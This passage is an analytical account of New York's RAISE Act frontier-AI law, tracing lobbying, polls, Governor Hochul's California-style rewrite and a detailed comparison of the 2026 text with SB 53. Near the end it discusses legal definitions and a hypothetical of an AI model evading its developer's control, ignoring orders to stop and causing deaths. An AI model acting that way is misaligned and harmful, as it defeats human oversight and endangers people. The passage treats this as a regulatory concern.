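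Open models gave the opponents a stronger argument. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) argued that projects which publish their models would shut down or leave the state, because they can't watch every user. AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, had told legislative leaders that the bill would effectively block the release of the largest open models in New York. The risk was real for a developer like Meta. Some of CCIA's other objections were out of date. It told Hochul that the bill would remove legal protections developers use to manage their risk. It was probably referring to a clause voiding contracts that shifted liability to customers, but the sponsors had deleted that clause on 9 June. It also warned of lawsuits, although the June text gave private citizens no right to sue.

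The sponsors replied mostly by quoting the industry's own warnings. In their July release, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), they accused technology companies and investors of a "disinformation campaign" and cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had said that AI's ability to help create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world wasn't taking the company's warnings seriously. "Sam Altman is right," the sponsors wrote. His remark is decent evidence that he was worried, or wanted people to think so. But he had not endorsed the RAISE Act, and agreeing that a danger exists doesn't commit anyone to a particular law.

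### The proposal to stop states from legislating

Hedger ended his letter by asking Hochul to support a federal approach instead. Congress had no such law, only the Republican proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. The sponsors had responded to that proposal on 12 May in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), calling it "a 10-year regulatory vacuum" and arguing that nobody can declare a fast-changing technology safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade.

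They were right that ten years is a very long time in this field. ChatGPT had then been public for two and a half years. Supporters of the ban could answer that it restricted only the states and left Congress free to act. That answer would have been stronger if the proposal had included federal safety rules to replace the state rules it blocked. The speed of change is also a problem for the sponsors, because a state law with fixed thresholds goes out of date.

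On 1 July the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. This ended the most immediate legal threat to the RAISE Act, although President Trump pursued the same aim by executive order in December.

### Spending against Bores

Bores was by then running for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. In November, before Hochul had decided, the political group Leading the Future entered the race against him. Its funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* estimates that the group spent more than $8 million against Bores, while groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting him. Over $13 million of that support came from a group that Anthropic funds indirectly. On 23 June 2026 Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, by 39%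 to 35% with most votes counted. Lasher was a former policy director for Hochul and had her endorsement, along with at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, so the result is weak evidence about the RAISE Act. The spending against Bores may even have helped him, as his chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% in November to 31% on the eve of the vote.

### Polls and letters in support

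Supporters' main evidence of public backing was a poll taken before the bill passed. Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, reported that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it, with support at 87% among Democrats and 82% among Republicans. His firm, Beacon Research, had interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

Shelter published the result as sponsored content and gave neither the wording of the question nor the name of whoever paid for the poll. The wording matters because few voters could have known the bill well enough to judge it without a description. Shelter describes the bill as requiring companies to test for catastrophes, such as disruption of the power grid, before they release a product. If the interviewers used a similar description and mentioned no cost, a result near 84% would be expected. The poll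 also tested a version of the bill with audits and employee protections, which the sponsors dropped on 9 June, the day Shelter's article appeared.

Shelter gives support as 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 84%. Either support among all other voters was much lower, or one of the numbers is wrong.

A later and more independent survey, Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (April 2026), asked about AI in general. New Yorkers said by 43% to 37% that the disadvantages of AI were too great. This is consistent with public support for some kind of regulation, but it doesn't measure support for this bill.

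By December, supporters were urging people to call the governor. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, an online post, counted 161 bills on her desk on 9 December and only five, including the RAISE Act, that she had not yet requested. It gave two likely reasons for the delay. Hochul might want to sign during the holidays, when fewer people would notice, or she might be holding out for terms closer to SB 53.

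On 12 December a group of parents, some of whom attributed their children's deaths to the harms of chatbots and social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, published their letter. More than 150 parents signed it, according to news coverage that Tech Oversight Project quoted three days later.

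The parents wrote, inaccurately, that the bill would stop a company from releasing a model that "encourages self-harm in minors" until the company had fixed the problem. The ban applied only to a risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot with millions of young users might conceivably do harm on that scale, but one that drove a single child to suicide, the kind of loss the parents were writing about, would not have met the definition.

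They also praised the bill for relying on transparency "like California's newly enacted SB 53", which blurred the difference they were asking Hochul to preserve. The day before, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) had reported that she proposed replacing the legislature's text with text taken almost word for word from California's law.

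## The governor's proposed replacement and her reasons, December 2025

On 9 December 2025 the legislature delivered the RAISE Act to Hochul. The same day, she sent it back with the text crossed out and wording from California's SB 53 in its place. Before she signed the bill ten days later, Bores and Gounardes won back the 72-hour reporting deadline, a higher fine for repeat violations and some firmer wording on safety plans, but they lost the ban on releasing a dangerous model.

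Hochul's staff must have prepared the replacement before she asked for the bill to be delivered to her. The sponsors then had until Saturday 20 December, when her ten days to act ran out, to negotiate over an entirely new text.

### Ten days of bargaining

Issie Lapowsky broke the story of Hochul's "redline", or marked-up version of the bill, in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. She relied on two anonymous sources who had read it, and both criticised it. One complained that California's SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling, and one summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it". *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), whose reporter saw the proposal on 11 December, confirmed that it closely mirrored California's law, so the evidence for the similarity doesn't come only from anonymous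 critics.

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". As Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, the order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". The order can't repeal state AI laws, but it directs federal agencies to challenge them, partly through an "AI Litigation Task Force" in the Justice Department, and threatens states with the loss of some federal broadband money.

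Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to use several arguments, two of which apply to the RAISE Act. The first, which NetChoice had made in June, is that requiring developers to publish a safety plan compels speech. The second is that New York's rules would in practice dictate how a developer manages its model everywhere, violating the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may burden trade with one another. This second argument is somewhat weaker if New York copies California, because a company that obeys one law then mostly obeys both. The firm's remaining argument, that state laws on bias might push a model towards false answers, has little to do with the RAISE Act, which contains no rules on bias.

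The order can't have prompted Hochul's redline, because she sent it two days earlier. But Trump had said that week that he would sign such an order, and Congress had recently left a similar block on state laws out of its annual defense bill, so her staff knew federal action against them was likely.

Supporters of the June text spent the following week asking Hochul to drop her changes. After the parents' letter of 12 December, Sacha Haworth, director of Tech Oversight Project, accused technology companies of a "scorched-earth campaign" against basic safeguards in a statement on 15 December. Talks had meanwhile stalled. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the governor treated her proposal as a best offer, and legislators would not accept a bill that weak.

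MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill if they refused. Before the redline, insiders had told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that they thought an outright veto unlikely, particularly once California had a law. Her threat may therefore not have been entirely convincing, which may be why Hochul changed what she had presented as a final offer. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) dates the agreement to Friday 19 December, the day she signed.

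### What each side asked for and what it got

David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, also spoke to people who had read the redline. His account matches Lapowsky's and City & State's on the redline's main terms. Legislators introduced the agreed wording in January as A9449, which is on the New York State Senate's website.

| Subject | June 2025 text | Hochul's proposal | Agreement |
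|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if a death was imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury was imminent |
| What a developer must report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly harm that had already happened | Mostly harm that had already happened |
| Safety plan | Protections that reduce the risk of critical harm | The developer's general approach to each risk | How the developer "handles" each risk, "in detail" |
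| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million for any violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Releasing a model at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing | Not covered | Not covered |

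Hochul got most of what she wanted on penalties. She had proposed a flat $1 million, and the agreement sets that as the maximum for a first violation. The maximum for repeat violations is $3 million, compared with the $30 million the sponsors had sought.

The sponsors did better on reporting. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, a *New York Law Journal* article, the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) report that some of those involved pushed hard for a 15-day limit, but the agreement kept the 72-hour limit. Legislators also changed when the 72 hours begin. Under Hochul's proposal, a company would have reported only once it was certain an incident had occurred, but under the agreement a reasonable belief is enough.

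The sponsors' own account, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists these points among the protections that go beyond California's. It also lists wider access to incident reports within government and a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fees on developers will fund the office, which can write rules, assess the fees and publish an annual report.

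Besides the ban, the sponsors' largest loss was probably the test for which companies the law covers. City & State noted that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing. A developer that had spent $2 billion on computing and had $50 million in revenue would have had to meet every requirement in the June text. Under the agreement, it must publish a short report with each new model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety plan. The attorney general's fines apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

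One of Lapowsky's sources also complained that, by dropping distilled models, Hochul had "let China off the hook". The source was thinking of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly trained its models by distillation. The concern about DeepSeek is fair, but the claim about China is too broad because the agreed text counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. A laboratory owned by a large Chinese technology company could still have to meet every requirement if it trained a model above the computing threshold.

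### The approval memorandum

Hochul gave her formal reasons in Approval Memorandum 76, dated 19 December. The overlapping passages quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine and by Berman and Oberfield contain one criticism of the June text and a short list of agreed changes.

Hochul writes that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and that she and the legislature have agreed on "certain clarifications". Under these changes, developers will publish AI frameworks with "standardized criteria" and report critical safety incidents to a new office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If someone unconnected with the developer has modified the model, the developer may explain in its report what it doesn't know.

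The complaint about specificity had some basis, and NetChoice had made much the same one in June about words such as "reasonable". The agreed text lists ten subjects that every large developer's plan must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using a model internally. This will make companies' plans easier to compare. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could cover the same ten subjects and accept very different levels of risk.

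The rest of Hochul's changes went beyond "clarifications." She dealt with the vagueness of "unreasonable risk" by removing the ban that used the phrase. She could instead have asked for a clearer standard, such as holding each company to risk criteria it had set in advance, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

Hochul also writes of "adding" the duties to publish a plan and to report within 72 hours, but the June text already had both. The 72-hour deadline was new only compared with her own proposal, which had allowed 15 days. The quoted passages do not mention the removal of the ban, the lower fines or the revenue test, all of which made the law weaker or narrower.

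The provision on modified models is mainly useful to companies that publish their weights. If someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and causes harm with it, the original developer may know very little about what happened. Berman and Oberfield interpret the provision as a limit on liability, but the sentence in the memorandum covers only what a company may write in a report. The reporting section of A9449 has no matching sentence, but it wouldn't prevent developers from admitting what they don't know.

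None of the quoted passages cites a study, a test or an incident as evidence that AI is dangerous. The press release from Hochul's office did mention risk. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Caitlin Andrews for an association of privacy professionals, quotes the release as crediting AI with "groundbreaking scientific advances", new medicines and the automation of dull work, while noting "the potential for serious risks". Bores had used the phrase "groundbreaking scientific advances" at the start of his March memorandum, but he then wrote about cyberattacks and human extinction.

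At the end of the year, the sponsors were still specific about the danger. Berman and Oberfield quote the sponsors, who, in their statement of the bill's purpose, warned about AI that could "aid in the production of bioweapons" and get around its developers' controls. When the bill was signed, the sponsors again cited the International AI Safety Report and the California report's line about a closing window, and added no newer evidence. In A9449, lawmakers wrote only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have catastrophic abilities.

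### The reasons Hochul gave in public

In the release, Hochul also justified the law by calling it "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" and by faulting the federal government for failing to protect the public. On X, she wrote that Washington "doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI". The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's summary, *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*, treats federal inaction as her justification for the law.

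Federal inaction is a good reason for a state to pass a law, but not a reason to prefer Hochul's text to the June one, which would have filled the gap just as well. While the redline was under discussion, her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told reporters that New York was leading with "common-sense laws" in the absence of federal leadership, which also doesn't favour either text.

The argument for a single benchmark supports using California's wording. The largest developers would have to follow SB 53 from 1 January 2026 anyway, and a second set of definitions and deadlines would cost them money without necessarily making anyone safer.

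If the companies already have to meet these requirements in California, a New York copy is less useful, because it mainly adds a second attorney general who can punish violations. Lapowsky made this point, and one of her sources, describing Hochul's opening proposal, saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. The agreement added a state office, a shorter deadline and larger fines for repeat violations, each of which makes New York's law more useful and the benchmark slightly less uniform.

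### The motives that others alleged

Critics suspected Hochul had rewritten the bill to please the technology industry. Dayen reported that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had recently held fundraisers for her. Conway had opposed the bill for months. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated the amendments in early 2026, cited a *New York Times* report that she had gone to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels.

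Supporters of the bill raised money for her too. Bores co-hosted an event in Manhattan on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul had let the bill linger so that she could collect from both sides. Neither Dayen nor San Francisco Public Press gives a total for the technology industry's events, so their accounts don't show which side gave more.

One of Lapowsky's sources instead said that Leading the Future had frightened the governor, and called her response a "gut reaction". The group had just begun running an advertisement attacking Bores over the RAISE Act, more than six months before his primary. Devoe told Lapowsky that "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions".

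None of this proves why Hochul acted. The fundraisers gave industry figures access to her, but the bill's supporters had access too, and she had an ordinary policy reason to want the two states' laws to match. The evidence that lobbying shaped the text is firmer. Technology companies had been asking for something closer to SB 53, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that their lobbyists won changes by arguing that companies needed uniform state rules. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the amendment.

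A Tech:NYC representative had told *The New York Times* that the group wanted the bill to resemble California's law more closely, but Lapowsky's sources said that in talks with lawmakers it had preferred some of the RAISE Act's own wording. If the sources were right, Hochul gave the industry more than its local lobby had requested. She might have done so simply to make the two laws match, or because she was listening to Silicon Valley more than to New York's own companies.

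San Francisco Public Press also reports that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators supported the bill. This shows that the supporters were well organised, but it is weak evidence of opinion in the state, because people who write to legislators about AI safety are not typical voters.

### Reactions to the signing

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI start-ups, welcomed the result. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told *The New York Times* that the company still preferred a federal standard but that the New York and California laws together were "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic also expressed support, according to Andrews, and both companies thought it helpful for two large states to have similar laws. Anthropic had been the only major developer to publicly support California's SB 53.

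OpenAI's praise came in the same month that Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps to fund, attacked Bores. The group had called the June version "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic". Hochul's rewrite addressed most of the patchwork complaint, but the group kept spending against Bores.

Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". In a speech on 8 January, Governor Newsom described SB 53 as "a template for the nation" and said that New York had "adopted our approach".

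Safety advocates welcomed the law more cautiously. Travis Hall, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, applauded both states but said their laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". Before the agreement, Dayen had accused Hochul of "gutting" the bill and warned that Trump's effort to block state laws might become unnecessary if states adopted the industry's preferred text.

Gounardes told City & State, "We have passed now the strongest law in the country," and Bores said the deal had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". By January, Gounardes spoke more openly about what he had given up. He said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to incident reporting. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," he said, adding that he would try to change it later.

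### Watered down, or stronger than California's

Critics are right that Hochul's agreement watered down the June text. It dropped the ban, cut maximum fines by 90%, and required fewer companies to write a safety plan. San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from SB 53 are about 95% the same as the original.

The sponsors compare the agreement with SB 53, and most of their claims are correct. New York has a shorter deadline, a fine for repeat violations three times as high as California's $1 million cap, and its own office. The department's power to write rules could matter most. According to MultiState, the department may consider requiring further reports or publications, so New York could become stricter without another vote in the legislature. San Francisco Public Press gives this power too little weight when it concludes that the two laws are almost indistinguishable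 in effect, although the power's value depends on how the department uses it.

The shorter deadline would probably not apply to some serious incidents. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, and the theft hurts nobody but clearly makes a biological attack more likely. Under the June text, the developer would have had three days to report it. Under the agreement, the developer would probably not have to report it at all, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, said the sponsors had deliberately closed this gap in their own bill because they saw such a theft as a "red flag".

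Gounardes's claim that the law is the strongest in the country is harder to defend. California's law took effect a year earlier and protects employees of AI companies who report dangers, which New York's agreement does not do. Bores told MultiState that New York's general labor law already covers most, if not all, of this conduct. If so, he gave up little by dropping the protection in June, but a clause written for AI would still have made it clearer to engineers whether they were protected.

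The agreement was clearly better than Hochul's opening proposal and probably better than a veto, which would have left New York with no law of its own. But it was much weaker than the bill both houses had passed in June.

### The text Hochul actually signed

As with any chapter amendment, Hochul's signature enacted the bill as passed, including the ban and the $30 million fine. Several descriptions published at the time mixed up different versions of the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine listed an annual outside audit, which the sponsors had deleted in June, and Bloomberg Government wrote that developers would be "liable for cyberattacks". The agreed fines are for failing to publish or report, making false statements, and breaking the company's own plan. A developer doesn't owe a fine merely because its model was used in an attack.

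Berman and Oberfield wrote that the law would be enforceable 90 days after the signing. That was correct for the June text, which was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, but the agreed replacement moved the date to 1 January 2027. If legislators had failed to pass the replacement, the stricter June text would have taken effect. Richling told San Francisco Public Press that if they hadn't finished by 19 March, they were "not doing our jobs correctly". Both houses had passed the replacement by that date, but Hochul signed it on 27 March, so the June text appears to have been in force for eight days.

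## The 2026 text compared with the June 2025 text and SB 53

The 2026 text is the only version of the RAISE Act in which the legislature gives its own reasons for the law. It opens with ten legislative findings, while the March and June 2025 texts have none and left readers to find the reasons in the sponsors' memoranda, press releases and speeches. Legislators copied nearly all of the findings from SB 53 but left out most of what California's legislators had written about danger.

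### The ten findings

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) begins with sixteen findings. New York's legislators reused ten of them in the same order, changing a few words in most.

In the official print from the New York State Senate (2026), legislators begin by declaring that New York "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". California's legislators had already made the same claim about California in SB 53. Before that, the findings in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed, opened with almost the same sentence.

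| Subject | SB 53 | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | Medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, climate science | Medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, climate modeling |
| Expert advice | A state working group has recommended "sound principles" | Left out |
| Balance | Targeted measures should weigh AI's benefits against material risks | Left out |
| Employees | Whistleblower protections are a key way to increase transparency | Left out |
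| Danger | Concern about catastrophic risks from misuse and malfunction, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control | Concern about catastrophic risks |
| Smaller companies now | The law should avoid burdening those behind the frontier | Left out |
| Smaller companies later | Their models may become dangerous and need new legislation | Left out |
| Evidence | The California report and legislative testimony reflect advances that could pose catastrophic risks | Left out |
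| Purpose of incident reports | To help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" | To help the government "monitor effectively" |

Legislators cut the list of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which are three of the four harms in the passage Gounardes quoted from the International AI Safety Report on the day of the vote. This removed the words closest to the sponsors' evidence. They kept only the statement that "there is concern" about advanced AI having catastrophic capabilities, without saying who is concerned or how likely they think the danger is.

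New York's legislators name no study, test, incident or expert in the ten findings. California's legislators named few, but they pointed to a working group and its report. Newsom had convened the group after vetoing SB 1047, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Bores and Gounardes had cited the working group's report for months and could also have cited an OpenAI system card and an international scientific review, though a reference to another state's working group might have looked odd in a New York statute.

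The eighth finding is that the major developers already publish safety frameworks but not all of them provide sufficient information. Both claims can be checked, but legislators gave no support for either. The index in the California report, in which developers averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks, would have supported the second.

This matters less for a disclosure law than it would have for the June text. Seven of the ten findings concern transparency, public trust or incident reports, and someone could agree with all seven without believing that a catastrophe is likely. A government that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is has good reason to ask the people who build it, but the findings would have been a weak justification for banning the release of a model.

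The missing list of dangers could still matter in court. NetChoice had argued that a duty to write safety plans compels speech, and a state defending such a duty would want to show what harm it is trying to prevent. California's lawyers could cite a finding that names three harms, while New York's would have to rely on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which does mention weapons and cyberattacks.

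### How the replacement passed

Legislators did not change the replacement after introducing it. The New York State Assembly (2026) print of A9449 has the same text as S8828 and the same drafting number, LBD00047-16-6. The June text, in the Senate's B print, is numbered LBD00047-15-5, so the governor's California wording appears to have gone into the sponsors' drafting file as the next version of their bill.

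The Senate passed S8828 by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January 2026, without debate, according to its stenographic record. S8828 was one of 17 bills the Senate passed this way that afternoon, and many of the others also amended laws from 2025. Senator Walczyk cast the only vote against it. He was also the only senator to oppose five of the other bills, so his vote probably had little to do with AI.

The vote is weak evidence of support for the new text. Hochul had already signed the June text, and rejecting the replacement would have left that stricter law in place. Senators could therefore have voted yes because they disliked AI regulation, or no because they wanted a stronger law.

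The Assembly referred the bill to its Ways and Means Committee the same day, substituted it for A9449 on 25 February and passed it on 11 March. BillSponsor summarizes the bill as implementing transparency requirements and creating an office, without mentioning that it also repealed a ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the amendments to Hochul's complaint that the June text lacked "adequate specificity", which legislators addressed by aligning it with California's law. Hochul also publicly called for a single benchmark. Clearer duties and matching rules are thus two general reasons for the rewrite, but they don't explain why New York departed from SB 53 in some places.

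### The three laws side by side

| | June 2025 text | SB 53 | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Anyone training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | Same as SB 53 |
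| Safety plan | Published and sent to two state offices; describes "reasonable" protections | Published; describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Published; describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Results of risk tests | Kept on file | Summary published with each release | Same as SB 53 |
| Release at an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Internal use of a model | Plan, safeguards and ban all apply | Plan must cover it; risk summaries go to the state every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, but the office must agree to a different schedule |
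| Reportable incidents | Known critical harm, or events showing an increased risk of it | Mostly harm that has already happened | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
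| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million; court orders also available | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fees and ownership statement | None | None | Both, for large developers |
| Power to make rules | None | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules | General, including new reporting duties |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | None | Yes | None |

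### Two developers under the old and new tests

The June text applied a computing test and a cost test to each model. If *N* is the number of operations used in training and *p* is the market price of one operation, a model (other than a distilled one) counted only if

*N* > 10^26 and *p* × *N* > $100 million.

When a billion billion operations cost $1, the two tests cover the same models. At any lower price, the cost test is stricter. At 60 cents, a model would need about 1.7 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost test, and at 25 cents it would need 4 × 10^26. As computing became cheaper, the June text would have excluded increasingly large models unless the legislature lowered the dollar figure. The 2026 text has only the computing test, so cheaper computing brings more models under the law.

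Once a model passes that test, the developer's revenue determines how much it must do. For example, take two hypothetical companies, each with one frontier model and no affiliates. Developer A spent $150 million on a single training run above 10^26 operations and has $300 million in annual revenue. Developer B's single run, also above 10^26, cost $60 million, and its annual revenue is $2 billion.

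| | A, June text | A, 2026 text | B, June text | B, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published summary of risk tests | No | No | No | Yes |
| Basic report with each release | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, for fewer kinds of event | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fees | No | No | No | Yes |
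| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | None under the Act's main penalty section | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the 2026 text, A must publish a few facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, along with a way to contact the company. It must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general can seek the Act's fines only from large developers, so A would pay no fine for ignoring these duties.

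If both companies paid the same price for computing, A's model used two and a half times as much as B's. A is therefore more likely to have the more capable model, yet B has nearly all the duties. The revenue test depends on the previous calendar year, so if A earned $600 million in 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028.

MultiState describes the new coverage rule as conforming to California's, and conformity is the only reason on record for the rule in New York. California's legislators explained that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and they warned that such companies might need regulating later. New York's legislators kept the revenue test but deleted both statements.

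California's explanation does not fit A very well. A is smaller than B, but it isn't obviously behind the frontier, and a company that can spend $150 million on one model can probably afford to write a safety plan. The revenue test is easier to apply, though, because a company's accounts record its revenue, whereas the June text required each developer to estimate its own computing costs from average cloud prices.

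The June text exempted academic research at any accredited college or university. The 2026 text limits this exemption to institutions in New York State and adds the Empire AI consortium by name. The final law therefore contains the exemption that industry groups had wrongly attributed to the bill in May 2025. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a wish to match California can't explain the change, and the legislators' findings don't mention it.

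### What counts as a catastrophe

The 2026 text lowers the casualty threshold from 100 to 51. Both of the plane crashes that Jake Blumencranz imagined on the Assembly floor, with 110 and 87 people on board, would exceed the new threshold. Neither New York's findings nor California's explain the new number.

Published summaries of the Act differ on whether it covers a model that evades control. The enacted text does. It lists three ways a model can create a catastrophic risk:

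- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The June text's definition of critical harm had no counterpart to the third item, although the text required developers to test whether a model could evade control. The new item does not require conduct resembling a crime. If a model running a chemical plant ignored orders to stop and caused an explosion that killed 60 people, the event would qualify even if no one could attribute a criminal state of mind to the model.

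The definition is narrower in other respects. The June text covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while the 2026 text covers cyberattacks and four named crimes. It also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a model acting alone stole $2,000 from each of a million people, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were a million separate incidents. The 2026 text also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. This could matter for biology, since much of a model's information about pathogens comes from published research.

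The 2026 text's requirement of "expert-level assistance" could exclude some weapons cases. A company could argue that its model gave an attacker only elementary advice, even if that advice was what a beginner needed. Under the June text, the quality of the model's help did not matter if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in a foreseeable attack. New York took the "expert-level" wording from California too, and neither legislature explained it.

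### What replaced the ban on dangerous releases

The 2026 text omits the June text's ban on releasing a dangerous model and its separate duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place. Instead, a large developer must follow its own published framework, which must cover ten subjects, including how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model. Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model capable of expert-level help with pathogens until outside testers have checked the safeguards. If it releases one without that check, the attorney general can seek a fine. If the company writes only that a committee will consider the test results, it can legally release the same model once the committee has done so.

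Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. They must describe their practices "in detail", though, so the attorney general could argue that a vague framework is not a "compliant document". Publication may also embarrass a company whose plan is much weaker than its competitors'. But the legislature did not set a minimum level of safety that every framework must meet.

A company can also change the commitments in its framework, and it has thirty days to publish a material change and a justification for it. It could therefore loosen its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. Outsiders would have some warning, since the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release.

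The 2026 text also sets much smaller fines than the June text. The maximum for three violations by the same company would have been $70 million under the June text, but is $7 million under the 2026 text and $3 million under SB 53. The penalty section of the 2026 text provides only for fines, not court orders, although the attorney general keeps any powers under other laws.

Hochul's complaint about specificity is the closest thing to a stated reason for dropping the ban. A faint trace of the ban remains in the tenth finding, where legislators declare that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no operative section requires due care.

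The 2026 text requires more public disclosure than the June text, which would have let developers keep their test results private. Large developers must now publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. Most of the findings relate directly to this change, which makes it the best-explained part of the law. A company may still report that it used no outside evaluators, so the rule does not replace the annual audit that the sponsors gave up in June 2025.

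The 2026 text also broadens the rule against false statements. The June text prohibited a developer from knowingly making false statements in the documents the law required. The 2026 text covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management, unless the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The attorney general might have a case against a large developer whose chief executive claimed in an interview that every model had been through biological testing when some had not.

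The 2026 text gives state officials less access to information. Under the June text, the attorney general and the homeland security division could have demanded a nearly complete copy of a developer's safety plan, and the developer would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The 2026 text requires only that a developer explain its redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years, and it gives no official an express right to see that version.

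### Models that a company keeps to itself

In the 2026 text, as in SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to someone else. The June 2025 text also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, and its ban and safeguards applied to that use.

Large developers must still cover internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 lets a developer set another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York the office must agree to it.

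Officials will therefore receive regular information about internal risks, which the June text did not require. But they can't fine a company for internal use of a model that creates an unreasonable risk unless the company has also broken its own framework or another duty. New York's legislators did not explain this change, which results from adopting California's definition of "deploy".

### Incidents and the 72-hour deadline

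The 2026 text and SB 53 list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
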